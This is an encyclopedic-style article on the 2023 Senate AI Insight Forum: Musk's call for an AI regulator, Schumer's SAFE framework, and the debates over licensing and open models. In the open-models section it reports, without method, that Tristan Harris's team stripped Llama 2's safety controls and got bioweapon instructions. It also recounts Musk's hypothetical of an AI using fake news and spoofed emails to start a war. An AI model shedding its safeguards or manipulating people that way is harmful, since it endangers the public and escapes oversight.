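# Elon Musk's call for an AI "referee" at the US Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forum

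## The forum and Musk's earlier calls for AI regulation

On 13 September 2023, US senators met privately with 22 guests to discuss how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). One guest was Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owned the social network X. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation* (2023) quotes Musk as saying that day, "We need a referee." He meant a government body that would make AI companies obey safety rules.

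The meeting was the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, held between September and December 2023.

### Why Schumer held private forums

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Businesses rushed to use such tools, which write text and computer code and produce images, and public worry about them grew just as fast. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that Congress was also uneasy about having passed no law on the harms of social media. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did not want to repeat the approach of letting "the techies figure it out, and we'll fix it later".

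Schumer began preparing for AI legislation in the spring of 2023, working with one other Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. On 6 June the four wrote to their colleagues to announce three senators-only briefings, including the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate, according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). The group was deliberately bipartisan. Schumer warned that "nothing will happen" if AI became a partisan issue, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*.

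He presented his plan on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The speech, which is printed in full in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, had one part on goals and one on procedure. The goals made up the SAFE Innovation Framework. Innovation was its "north star", and the four letters stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability:

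- *Security* covered the danger from foreign adversaries and criminal groups, and also the jobs that AI might take from workers.
- *Accountability* covered what companies do with AI, such as tracking children or building bias into hiring, and the rights of artists and inventors in their own work.
- *Foundations* meant democracy, and elections above all. Schumer feared that fabricated images of candidates could discredit a vote as early as 2024.
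- *Explainability* meant that users should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another. Schumer wanted companies to find a way of doing this that did not expose their algorithms.

The framework did not name a regulator, but Schumer argued that government had to impose safeguards because companies might not adopt them on their own, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do so". Musk had made much the same argument to US governors six years earlier.

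Others had already gone further than Schumer on who should impose the rules. One option was a regulatory agency, a government body that Congress empowers to make and enforce rules for an industry, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft. At a Senate hearing that spring, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had agreed with calls for such an agency. A stricter option was licensing, which requires a company to get government permission before it builds or releases certain AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted both, with an oversight authority that would audit certain systems for harms before granting a license.

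Schumer's speech also raised the balance between private and open AI systems. Anyone can download, run and modify an open model's parameters, the numbers that the system learns from data and that determine its output. In the 2023 debate, people usually called such models "open source". Licensing is hard to apply to them because a developer who has published a model no longer controls who runs it.

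In an ordinary committee hearing, witnesses read opening statements, and then each senator questions them for five minutes, often on a different issue from the last. Schumer thought this too slow for a technology that would have "evolved into something new" by the time Congress acted, and too scattered for a subject with almost no past legislation to build on. He wanted developers, scientists, workers and skeptics to argue with one another at one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months". The committees, which had held at least eight hearings on AI by early September, would still write the bills. At an event in July, Schumer described the experts talking to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat.

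Schumer told reporters that he closed the forum to the press because he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation, without the time limits and fixed format of a public hearing. Fortune (2023) reported that he also cited the need to hear from experts in a highly technical field, and compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that provided around $280 billion and was meant to increase US semiconductor manufacturing. The technical difficulty of AI is a reason to invite experts, but hardly a reason to hear them in private. Candor is the better argument, though several senators rejected it. Schumer said that some later forums could be open to the public.

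### Format, guests and attendance

The forum ran for about six hours in the Senate's Kennedy Caucus Room, in two sessions with a break for lunch. Before the event, Seddiq reported in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that Schumer would moderate the morning session with all 22 guests, and that Rounds would moderate the afternoon session, when deputies would replace some of the chief executives.

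Each guest, including Musk, had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and the hosts then led a discussion. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, described several such rounds, with the guests arguing among themselves. One round of 22 three-minute statements takes 66 minutes, which left much of the three-hour morning for discussion.

Senators other than the moderators could not ask the guests questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Axios (2023) that the guests sat at "a big roundtable, all by themselves", while the senators sat and asked nothing.

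Schumer's office had begun releasing names two weeks earlier (Edgerton, 2023, *Bill Gates, CEOs of IBM and Palantir to Join Schumer’s AI Forum*). VentureBeat's version of the final list breaks down as follows.

| Kind of guest | Names |
|---|---|
| Technology executives, current and former (12) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Bill Gates (formerly Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Alex Karp (Palantir), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Elon Musk (Tesla and X), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
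| Aerospace industry (1) | Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association) |
| Labor (2) | Elizabeth Shuler (AFL-CIO, a federation of unions), Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers) |
| Civil rights (2) | Janet Murguía (UnidosUS), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
| Film and writing (2) | Charles Rivkin (Motion Picture Association), Meredith Stiehm (Writers Guild) |
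| Research and technology ethics (3) | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology), Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley) |

The Writers Guild is also a union, so counting it, labor had three representatives. Industry had 13 of the 22 seats, but Schumer called the group "very balanced" in his opening remarks, printed in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. He said he had invited skeptics from labor, civil rights groups and the industry itself.

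All 100 senators were invited. Schumer said afterwards that "over 60" attended, according to the Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record on the website Tech Policy Press, gives more than 65, or about two-thirds of the Senate. The two figures are compatible, and either is remarkable for a meeting at which most senators could only listen.

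### What Musk had asked for before

Musk had been calling for AI regulation for years by then. He wrote in April 2023 that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Barack Obama to encourage it. Mollman (2023) notes in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* that the two men had dinner in February 2015. Musk's account is the only evidence of what they discussed.

His speech to the National Governors Association on 15 July 2017 is much better documented. Musk told the governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and argued for regulating it early. He said that normally bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and the government sets up a regulatory agency only after many years. In his view, society could survive that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food because they harmed only some people, but AI threatened civilization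 as a whole. He feared that "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation", the disaster would already have happened.

That last wording is a paraphrase. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) quotes Musk as saying that "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it's too late".

Musk's other argument was that a company that slows down while its rivals press on will lose to them, and its shareholders will ask why. Only an outside authority can stop everyone at once, so he wanted regulators to tell companies to pause and check that their systems were safe, "for all the teams in the game". His model was the FAA. In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he said that being regulated is "pretty irksome", but that nobody would want to trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter. He added that he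 was against overregulation.

The case for acting early depends on the premise that AI endangers civilization. To support that premise, Musk gave the governors a hypothetical example in which an AI uses fake news and spoofed email accounts to start a war and raise the value of defense investments. Zuckerberg was among those who criticized the speech. Fortune (2017) reported that by early August Musk had added "a dose of pragmatism" to his usual warnings.

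On 17 February 2020, Musk responded to an article about OpenAI by posting, "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla." Asked whether national governments or global bodies should regulate them, he answered "Both", according to Digital Trends (2020).

Musk had earlier used the word "referee" about government in general. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Talks Brain Chips, Infrastructure Bill, Dropping Acid* (2021) records him saying in December 2021, while arguing against a federal spending bill, that government should "be a referee but not a player on the field". Business Insider quotes a similar remark from what seems to be an earlier interview. Both times, he meant that government should stay out of business except to enforce the rules. It is unclear whether he used the word about AI before September 2023, though his 2017 remark about "teams in the game" comes close.

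Musk's calls for AI regulation became more frequent in 2023. In March he told Tesla investors that "some kind of, like, regulatory authority" should oversee AI development in the public interest. The same month he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Other signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. By December the letter had nearly 34,000 signatures. In April, after news that Schumer was preparing legislation, Musk posted, "Good news! AI regulation will be far more important than it may seem today."

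By July Musk sounded less hurried. In an online discussion on 12 July with Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, he called AI "a civilisational risk", according to Edgerton's report, and compared it to nuclear technology, which nobody may build without oversight. But NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reports that he advised policymakers to spend a few years learning about AI before they moved to "oversight, with consultation with industry". He also suggested an industry body that would regulate its own members, like the Motion Picture Association, whose chairman later joined him at the forum.

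This advice fits badly with Musk's forecast in the same conversation. Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years* reported that he expected an AI "smarter than any human, at anything" within five or six years. A few years of study would have used up much of that time, and in 2017 he had told the governors that waiting was a mistake.

### Musk's companies in September 2023

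The discussion of 12 July took place on the day Musk launched xAI, his own AI company. He said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to build an AI "in a good way". Two days later he said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Musk had cofounded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. He left its board in 2018, held no stake in it by 2023, and complained that it had become a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's control.

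xAI would train its models on data from Twitter, which Musk renamed X later that July, and might help Tesla with its self-driving software, according to South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk says xAI aims to ‘understand the universe’*. When he came to the Senate, Musk owned a new AI laboratory, a source of training data and a large share in a carmaker that depended on AI.

It is hard to judge how far these interests shaped his views. They cannot explain where the views came from, since Musk was asking for a regulator six years before xAI existed and had named Tesla among the companies to be regulated. The timing in 2023 is more awkward for him, because the Financial Times reported in April, within weeks of the pause letter, that he was planning a rival to OpenAI. A ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI far more than a company that had yet to release a model.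 But a permanent regulator with authority over every developer would have bound xAI as well.

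## What Musk told senators and reporters on 13 September 2023

Musk spoke about AI twice that day, first to the senators in private and then to reporters on his way out. Many outlets quoted what he told reporters. What he told the senators is harder to establish because the accounts come from other people in the room, most of whom would not give their names.

No public transcript of the session seems to exist. Senate Democrats published Schumer's opening remarks and his later comments to the press, but not the discussion. The Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* collects written statements from the October forum, but there seems to be no such collection for the first. *Top tech CEOs discuss future of AI on Capitol Hill* (Grisales) reports that the press could enter only at the start. Reporters still received prepared remarks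 by Zuckerberg, Pichai and Krishna. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) notes that Musk spoke off the cuff, so he probably had no text to hand out.

### On the record

Musk told reporters that "it's important for us to have a referee". FOX Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’* reports that he compared AI to sport, where games are better if someone makes sure that players "obey the rules, play fairly". He said a regulator would ensure that companies act safely and "in the interest of the general public", according to Euronews' *Elon Musk calls for AI 'referee' as tech moguls gather*. His reason, reported in Washington Examiner's *Musk calls for AI regulations due to ‘potential danger to the public’*, was that people want some oversight of anything that might endanger them.

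He also thought an AI agency "that stands on its own, similar to the FAA or FCC [Federal Communications Commission]" was likely at some point. Several outlets reported this forecast as a demand. Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*, citing CNBC, reports that he called for "a federal department of AI", a phrase that does not appear in his quoted remarks. The outlets were probably not far wrong about his wishes, since he clearly wanted a regulator and expected a separate agency.

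When asked, Musk said Congress was "not yet" ready. He saw a "strong consensus" for some regulation but did not know when it would come or what form it would take.

Musk said there was "some chance above zero that AI will kill us all", and that he thought the chance was low. SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023) adds his argument that "we have to be proactive rather than reactive" because civilization is fragile and the consequences of a mistake are severe. He had told the governors almost the same thing in 2017. The Independent's *Elon Musk warns of ‘civilisational risk’ posed by AI*, citing NBC News, reports that he called the question one of "civilizational risk", a danger to "all humans everywhere" rather than a contest between groups.

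### From inside the room

Edgerton gives the fullest account of Musk's private remarks, relying on one unnamed person. According to that person, Musk called AI a double-edged sword that could do great good but also threatened civilization. Musk later confirmed to reporters that he had made that comparison. He also spoke of civilizational risk outside the meeting, so his general message to the senators is not in doubt.

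The more specific remarks are known only from anonymous accounts. The person who told Jalonick and O'Brien that Musk and Schmidt had raised existential risks asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules, so anonymity alone is not a reason to distrust these accounts. But nobody can check the exact words or what was said just before them.

Edgerton's source said Musk told senators to worry about "deeper AI", not self-driving cars. Edgerton thought this apparently referred to deep learning, the technique of training many-layered networks on data. That reading is doubtful because self-driving software also uses deep learning, so Musk's contrast would make no sense. Musk apparently spoke of "deep AI" and superintelligence together when he described his talks in China, so he more likely meant systems with general abilities far beyond those of 2023.

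Musk was particularly concerned about data centers big enough to be seen from space, housing a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend. Satellites can already pick out an ordinary warehouse, so the description conveys scale but doesn't set a real threshold. A regulator could find such a large building more easily than a piece of software, though no account has Musk drawing that conclusion.

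Two reports cover his remarks on China, though they may share a source. Edgerton reports that Musk told the senators he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials on an earlier trip. Cecilia Kang reports in the New York Times that he said he had argued that, with exceptionally smart AI, "the Communist Party will no longer be in charge of China". His account is relevant to a common objection to American rules, that they would let China pull ahead. If China's leaders see superintelligence as a threat to their power, they too have a reason to restrain it, but Musk's account does not show that they agreed with him.

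Kang also quotes him as saying, "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off." The word "someone" suggests people misusing AI, while his remark to reporters was about AI itself killing everyone. A regulator would need different safeguards against each, because controls on who may use a model do little if the model itself goes wrong.

None of these accounts says that Musk proposed an agency to the senators or used the word "referee" in front of them. Witnesses disagree on whether the subject came up. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, said there was "no discussion" of whether AI needed a new agency, according to *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington* (Fung). But *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) lists an independent agency among the ideas discussed, and Schumer told reporters that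 he had heard a variety of opinions on whether a new or an existing agency should oversee AI, according to NBC Bay Area. Perhaps guests mentioned the idea in their statements and nobody took it up. Either way, the public knows the referee proposal from what Musk said outside the meeting.

### What the proposal contained

Outlets disagree about which agencies Musk named. FOX Business quotes him directly as naming the FAA and FCC, while The Independent and Newsio (2023) paraphrase him as naming the FAA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He may have said different things to different reporters, but the direct quotation is better evidence. The discrepancy matters because the three agencies regulate companies in different ways.

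| Agency | What it oversees | Main methods | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Aircraft, airlines, pilots, air traffic | Approves an aircraft design before airlines may use it; can ground aircraft later | Part of the Department of Transportation, under one administrator |
| FCC | Radio, television, telephone, satellite, cable | Licenses the use of radio frequencies; sets technical standards for devices that transmit | Commission of up to five members, outside any department |
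| SEC | Stocks, bonds and the firms that trade them | Makes companies disclose their finances; brings cases against those that mislead investors | Commission of up to five members, outside any department |

In 2023 the FCC was an independent commission, so it made decisions outside the president's direct chain of command. The FAA answers to the secretary of transportation, so it does not "stand on its own" in this sense. Musk may have meant only that AI should have a dedicated regulator.

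The FAA appears in every version, and Musk had already used it as his model in 2017. If an AI regulator worked the same way, a company would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. This suits Musk's fears better than the sports comparison, because a referee mostly penalizes fouls after players commit them, and a penalty would be useless after AI had ended civilization. Safety would be harder to test for AI than for aircraft. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks and compare the result with a required margin, but in 2023 AI developers had no comparable agreed test for a language model.

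In his published remarks, Musk did not say whether the regulator should cover all AI, certain uses of it, or only frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. He also did not name any tests, say whether they should come before training or before release, propose penalties, or explain how a referee would deal with open models. The pause letter he had signed in March was more specific, setting a threshold and a period for the pause. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was also more specific. Besides licensing, it would have let people sue companies over harms from AI, according to Fung.

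### His route from insight to law

Musk told reporters that the regulatory process "starts with insight", from a group formed to understand the situation. Proposed rules would follow, then objections from industry, and then "sort of a consensus", which would become "law or regulation".

The middle of this sequence resembles rulemaking, the procedure most federal agencies have followed since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule and invites written comments from anyone, not just the industry. It must consider the comments and explain its final rule, which is then binding. Companies can challenge the rule in court, and judges can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers or gave inadequate reasons.

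Those powers have to come from Congress. An agency cannot propose a binding rule on AI until a statute gives it authority over the matter, so a law must come near the start of the process, but Musk put it at the end. His "not yet" therefore postponed more than he may have realized, because a new regulator could not begin to write rules while Congress was still studying the issue.

US law does not require consensus either, so an agency may issue a rule over the industry's objections. Musk's own example shows why it sometimes should. He told reporters that carmakers had fought seatbelts for a very long time although the data clearly showed that belts saved lives, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968. Waiting for carmakers to agree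 would have delayed that requirement.

Musk's "proactive" is also hard to reconcile with his "not yet", given how soon he expected superintelligence. He could answer that setting up a group to study the problem is itself proactive, and that hasty rules might be bad ones. But he gave no end date for the study.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Musk argued that disaster was possible, without claiming it was likely, and would be bad enough to justify oversight. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason. The usual way to make this argument precise is to calculate the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, and then ask how much of it a precaution would remove and at what cost.

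To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 in 1,000, and a regulator would reduce it by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8 million deaths, and the regulator would prevent 800,000 of them on average. That is about as many people as die on American roads in 20 years, and preventing that many deaths would justify a large and expensive agency. If the chance is instead one in a billion, the expected loss is eight deaths, and the same regulator would prevent fewer than one on average.

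A risk that is "low" and "above zero" could make a precaution worthwhile or a waste of money. Musk gave reporters no figure that day and no evidence from which to derive one, so readers can't tell from his argument as he stated it which is the case here. Worse, if the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can seem to justify almost any rule. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a related objection in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* at the eighth forum that December. She observed that breakthroughs often bring claims that humanity has acquired a power that could destroy it, and urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about such claims. She told Miller that she put the danger from human-level AI in about the same range as other unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

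The comparison with particle accelerators also suggests the best reply. Physicists could argue that their machines were safe because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody had a comparable argument for AI more capable than people. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter with Musk, told Miller that skeptics would be entitled to their doubts if they knew how to control such systems, but that nobody at the eighth forum had claimed to know. He also rejected the request for a probability, because people are "not just trying to predict the weather" when their own decisions affect the outcome.

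Russell's reply shifts some of the burden of proof to developers, but it does not justify every precaution. Rules also do harm, for example by delaying medicines, and a full calculation would count that harm. The reply does justify relatively light oversight that produces evidence, such as making companies test their most powerful models and report the results. Justifying a power to block releases would require a better estimate of the danger than Musk offered.

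### Self-driving cars and self-interest

Musk's advice not to worry about self-driving cars was convenient for Tesla. That week, CleanTechnica (2023) pointed out that the company was relying more and more on AI for its driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Autopilot was under scrutiny after the deaths of some drivers. At the forum, Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, responded to Musk by questioning the safety of self-driving cars and named Autopilot. Musk did not respond, according to Kang's source.

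Two months later, GZERO Media (2023) made the broader criticism that Musk "has long played it both ways", warning about AI while investing in it. On this view, talk of future superintelligence draws regulators' attention away from products people already use, including Musk's own.

There are several reasons to doubt it. A general AI regulator would have covered xAI and also Tesla, as Musk had asked in his 2020 post. Cars already had a federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which had been investigating Autopilot since 2021, so they would still have been supervised if a new agency had left them out. The ranking also matches the contrast Musk drew between cars and AI when he spoke to the governors in 2017.

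These points make it unlikely that Musk wanted a regulator in order to protect Tesla, but they do not excuse his remark about cars. In his 2020 post, he did not say which of Tesla's products a regulator should examine, and Raji had asked about a system already on the road. Musk could sincerely believe that superintelligence was the greater danger and still owe the senators an answer about Autopilot, since he had the most to lose of anyone in the room from closer scrutiny of it.

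## What the other participants said, and objections to the forum

During the morning session, Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He told reporters that "every single person" raised a hand. Maria Cantwell said the same, according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). NBC Bay Area quotes Musk as describing an "overwhelming consensus" for some regulation, which is slightly weaker than unanimity, but nobody seems to have named a guest who did not raise a hand.

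The question was too broad to divide the guests. They could answer yes whether they wanted a powerful new agency or only technical standards. Even a guest who wanted no new law could agree, because government already regulated some AI. Federal investigators were examining Tesla's Autopilot, for example, and discrimination law applied to employers who used software to choose staff. The guests also answered in front of their rivals and most of the Senate, which made it awkward to say no.

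Schumer still made use of the answer. The next day he and Rounds described a bipartisan and private-sector consensus for oversight, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. Schumer also reminded the guests at the second forum of the vote. One of them, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, told Miller that the question then became "what" and "how". The guests at the first forum had disagreed on both.

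### A new agency or existing ones

Schumer told reporters that some guests wanted a new agency, while others wanted existing bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to take the lead, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in Press Herald. He did not say who held which view.

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and develops measurement methods and technical standards. It published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, but companies don't have to follow it. NIST could write the rules for a referee to enforce, but it has no power to fine a company or take a model off the market.

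Existing agencies can punish companies within their own fields, such as consumer protection or medical devices. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* recommended that later forums focus on enforcing the existing laws in such fields when AI is involved. This would work well for a biased lending tool, because lending already has regulators, but less well for a frontier model that can write code, discuss chemistry and draft contracts, since no single agency is responsible for all of that. A new agency would fill this gap, but creating it would require votes in both chambers, and Kevin McCarthy, the Republican speaker of the House, had already said a new agency was unnecessary.

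The guests came closer to agreement on two other ideas. Attendees told the Post there was some consensus for an international body resembling nuclear regulators, which Altman had earlier recommended to Congress. An unnamed attendee told Jalonick and O'Brien that there seemed to be broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. Supporting independent assessments goes further than the show of hands, because it means a company should not be the only judge of its own product. But it leaves open who would choose the assessors and what would happen to a system that failed.

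By the week of the forum, 15 companies had accepted voluntary White House standards that included security testing by outsiders, Kang reports. Three of them, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, had signed up the day before the forum. Nobody offered further commitments at the forum, according to Miller.

### Licensing

The week before the forum, Hawley and Blumenthal announced the most concrete plan for a licensing system, though it was still a framework rather than a finished bill. An independent office would license advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, developers would have to test their models before release and report serious incidents afterwards. The plan also included privacy requirements and penalties for violating civil rights, according to *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*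 (Confino, 2023).

Nadella's remarks at the forum do not seem to be on record, so the best guide to his position is that of his company, Microsoft, which had endorsed licensing. Altman had told a Senate committee in May that the government might require licenses and tests for models above some threshold of capability. After the forum, he told reporters more generally that "we all share the same incentives of getting this right".

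Arvind Krishna of IBM disagreed. He planned to tell the senators that "we should not create a licensing regime for AI," because it would "inevitably favor large, well-funded incumbents". IBM explained in IT-Online that it wanted government to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the algorithms themselves. Under such rules, a language model might face no special requirements when it recommends restaurants but strict ones when it sorts job applications. Krishna also wanted the law to hold both creators and users of AI accountable.

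His point about incumbents is serious. If a license costs $5 million in tests and lawyers, a company with $100 billion in revenue will barely notice, while a start-up may give up. Altman's threshold would largely solve this problem for small developers, because a company that cannot afford to train a frontier model would not need a license. It would not help a well-funded newcomer just above the threshold, and somebody would have to keep adjusting it as training became cheaper.

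IBM's alternative was to regulate uses of AI. Such rules apply once a business deploys a model in a hospital or bank, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will not declare a high-risk use. They also don't address Musk's fear of a model that is dangerous in itself. Licensing and use rules could therefore complement each other, and Hawley and Blumenthal's framework contained some of both.

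It is unclear how far the guests pursued this argument. Schumer said the morning group had not discussed licensing in detail and would return to it in the afternoon. Krishna probably raised his objection in his three-minute statement.

### Zuckerberg and Harris on open models

The sharpest exchange of the day was about open models. Meta had released its open language model Llama 2 in July. In his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), Zuckerberg gave four reasons for releasing models in this way:

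- Other countries were working on open models too, and the next best one came from Abu Dhabi. He thought it better for the world to adopt an American standard, set by companies that could work with the US government.
- Meta could make a model safer before release by selecting its training data, having testers attack it and training it further. Cloud companies could add filters to the versions that "most people will actually use".
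- Open software is generally more secure, because more people can look for faults and share the repairs.
- Free access lets smaller companies and individuals compete.

He added that Meta was "not zealots about this" and did not release everything. If AI systems came close to superintelligence, it would reconsider.

Tristan Harris, who cofounded the Center for Humane Technology, told the room that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 at little cost, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the Post. Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) confirms that Harris criticized Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Harris said in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided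 for the whole world what was 'safe'".

Zuckerberg's reply is a good one if the model only repeats what a search engine would find, because publishing it then hardly adds to the danger. But a model can also gather scattered information, explain it and answer follow-up questions, which might help someone who could not have pieced it together alone. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare people using the model with people using only a search engine. Harris's demonstration did not make this comparison, and nobody reported that an expert had checked whether the instructions would work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had told senators in July that the AI tools of the time could fill in some of the missing steps toward a biological weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. Llama 2 was weaker than the best of those tools, so it was probably not much of a danger in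 2023.

Harris had a stronger answer to Zuckerberg's second reason. If users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, Meta's work before release protects only those who leave them in place, and cloud filters don't affect a copy on a private computer. The comparison with ordinary software is also imperfect, because a repaired program helps people who install the update, but someone who wants the faulty version of a model can keep it. Meta had already lost control of its first LLaMA model, which it offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within days, the whole model was on a public file-sharing network, and US senators complained about this in a letter to the company that June.

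Bill Gates and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, also raised security concerns about open models. Krishna's prepared remarks supported open innovation. Altman took a middle position, telling reporters that some open models were "totally fine" but that developers might not want to release some future ones, and that "we need to evaluate the models as they go". This is close in principle to Zuckerberg's promise to reconsider, but the two men differed on who could be trusted to decide, and when. An evaluation has to come before release to be of much use, because nobody can recall a published model.

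### Which harms come first

Harris shared Musk's and Schmidt's concern about existential risks. He told Fox Business that AI could threaten humanity's existence if it continued unchecked on its current path (*Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*).

Deborah Raji, the only academic invited, tried to move the discussion to systems that fail in ordinary use. She told the Post that she wanted to counter the idea that danger comes mainly from AI working too well. She argued that GPT-4's good performance on the admission test for US medical schools did not make it fit to answer patients' questions. Someone would have to evaluate it in a medical setting, she said, where IBM's Watson had already failed. She was particularly worried about errors that affect people whom the training data leaves out or misrepresents.

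A regulator with Raji's priorities would visit hospitals, police departments and employers, and measure how often a product goes wrong and for whom. One that shared Musk's concern about civilizational risk would examine the most powerful models before release, perhaps before anyone had found a use for them. One agency could do both, but it would need two kinds of expertise, and Congress would have to decide how to divide the money.

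The labor leaders were worried about jobs and pay. Elizabeth Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, said working people feared AI would "make our jobs worse, make us earn less, maybe even cost us our jobs". She criticized film studios for threatening the livelihoods of writers and actors, with the studios' representative, Charles Rivkin, at the table. Hollywood's writers had been on strike since May, partly over AI. Shuler also described the experience of Ed Stackhouse, who rates the results of Google's search and AI products. According to CWA, his union, the point was that raters' working conditions affect how reliable those results are, which makes labor conditions a matter of safety as well as fairness.

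Shuler, who did not want to stop the technology, told a Harvard conference in December that workers and companies should develop it together, which she called "common sense" (*AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery*, 2023). Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union AFT asked for "both innovation and commonsense safeguards" in a statement, and urged Congress not to leave oversight to the companies that had created AI.

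Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, had warned Vice President Kamala Harris in July that AI could widen racial, income and gender gaps. She wanted companies to find and prevent problems "before they start", as Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Urges Vice President Harris to Protect against Discriminatory AI* (2023) quotes her. Musk also argued for acting early, but to prevent a very different harm. Wiley's organization later asked for civil rights protections in every law on AI governance, according to The Leadership Conference's *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship* (2024).

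Other guests emphasized AI's benefits. Gates talked about feeding the hungry. In his prepared remarks, Sundar Pichai listed four tasks for Congress: supporting innovation through research money and immigration law, using more AI in government, applying AI to problems such as detecting cancer, and helping workers through the transition. None of these would restrict AI developers, although Pichai told reporters that government should also build "the right safeguards".

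One guest wanted $32 billion for AI innovation, according to Senate Democrats' transcript of Schumer's comments. The speaker may have been Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later noted that the commission had recommended spending at least this much every year. Schumer listed bias, lost jobs and "doomsday scenarios" together as matters for government. The only harm he gave a deadline for was deception in the 2024 election. He said the guests had discussed doing "something fairly immediate" about fabricated images and the labeling of AI content.

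### Closed doors

Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He objected that senators were inviting "the biggest monopolists in the world" to advise them and then shutting the public out. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress had "always conducted its business in the sunshine", according to the Washington Examiner. This is not quite right, since the Senate had held a classified briefing on AI that summer, but an executive's opinion of licensing is not classified information.

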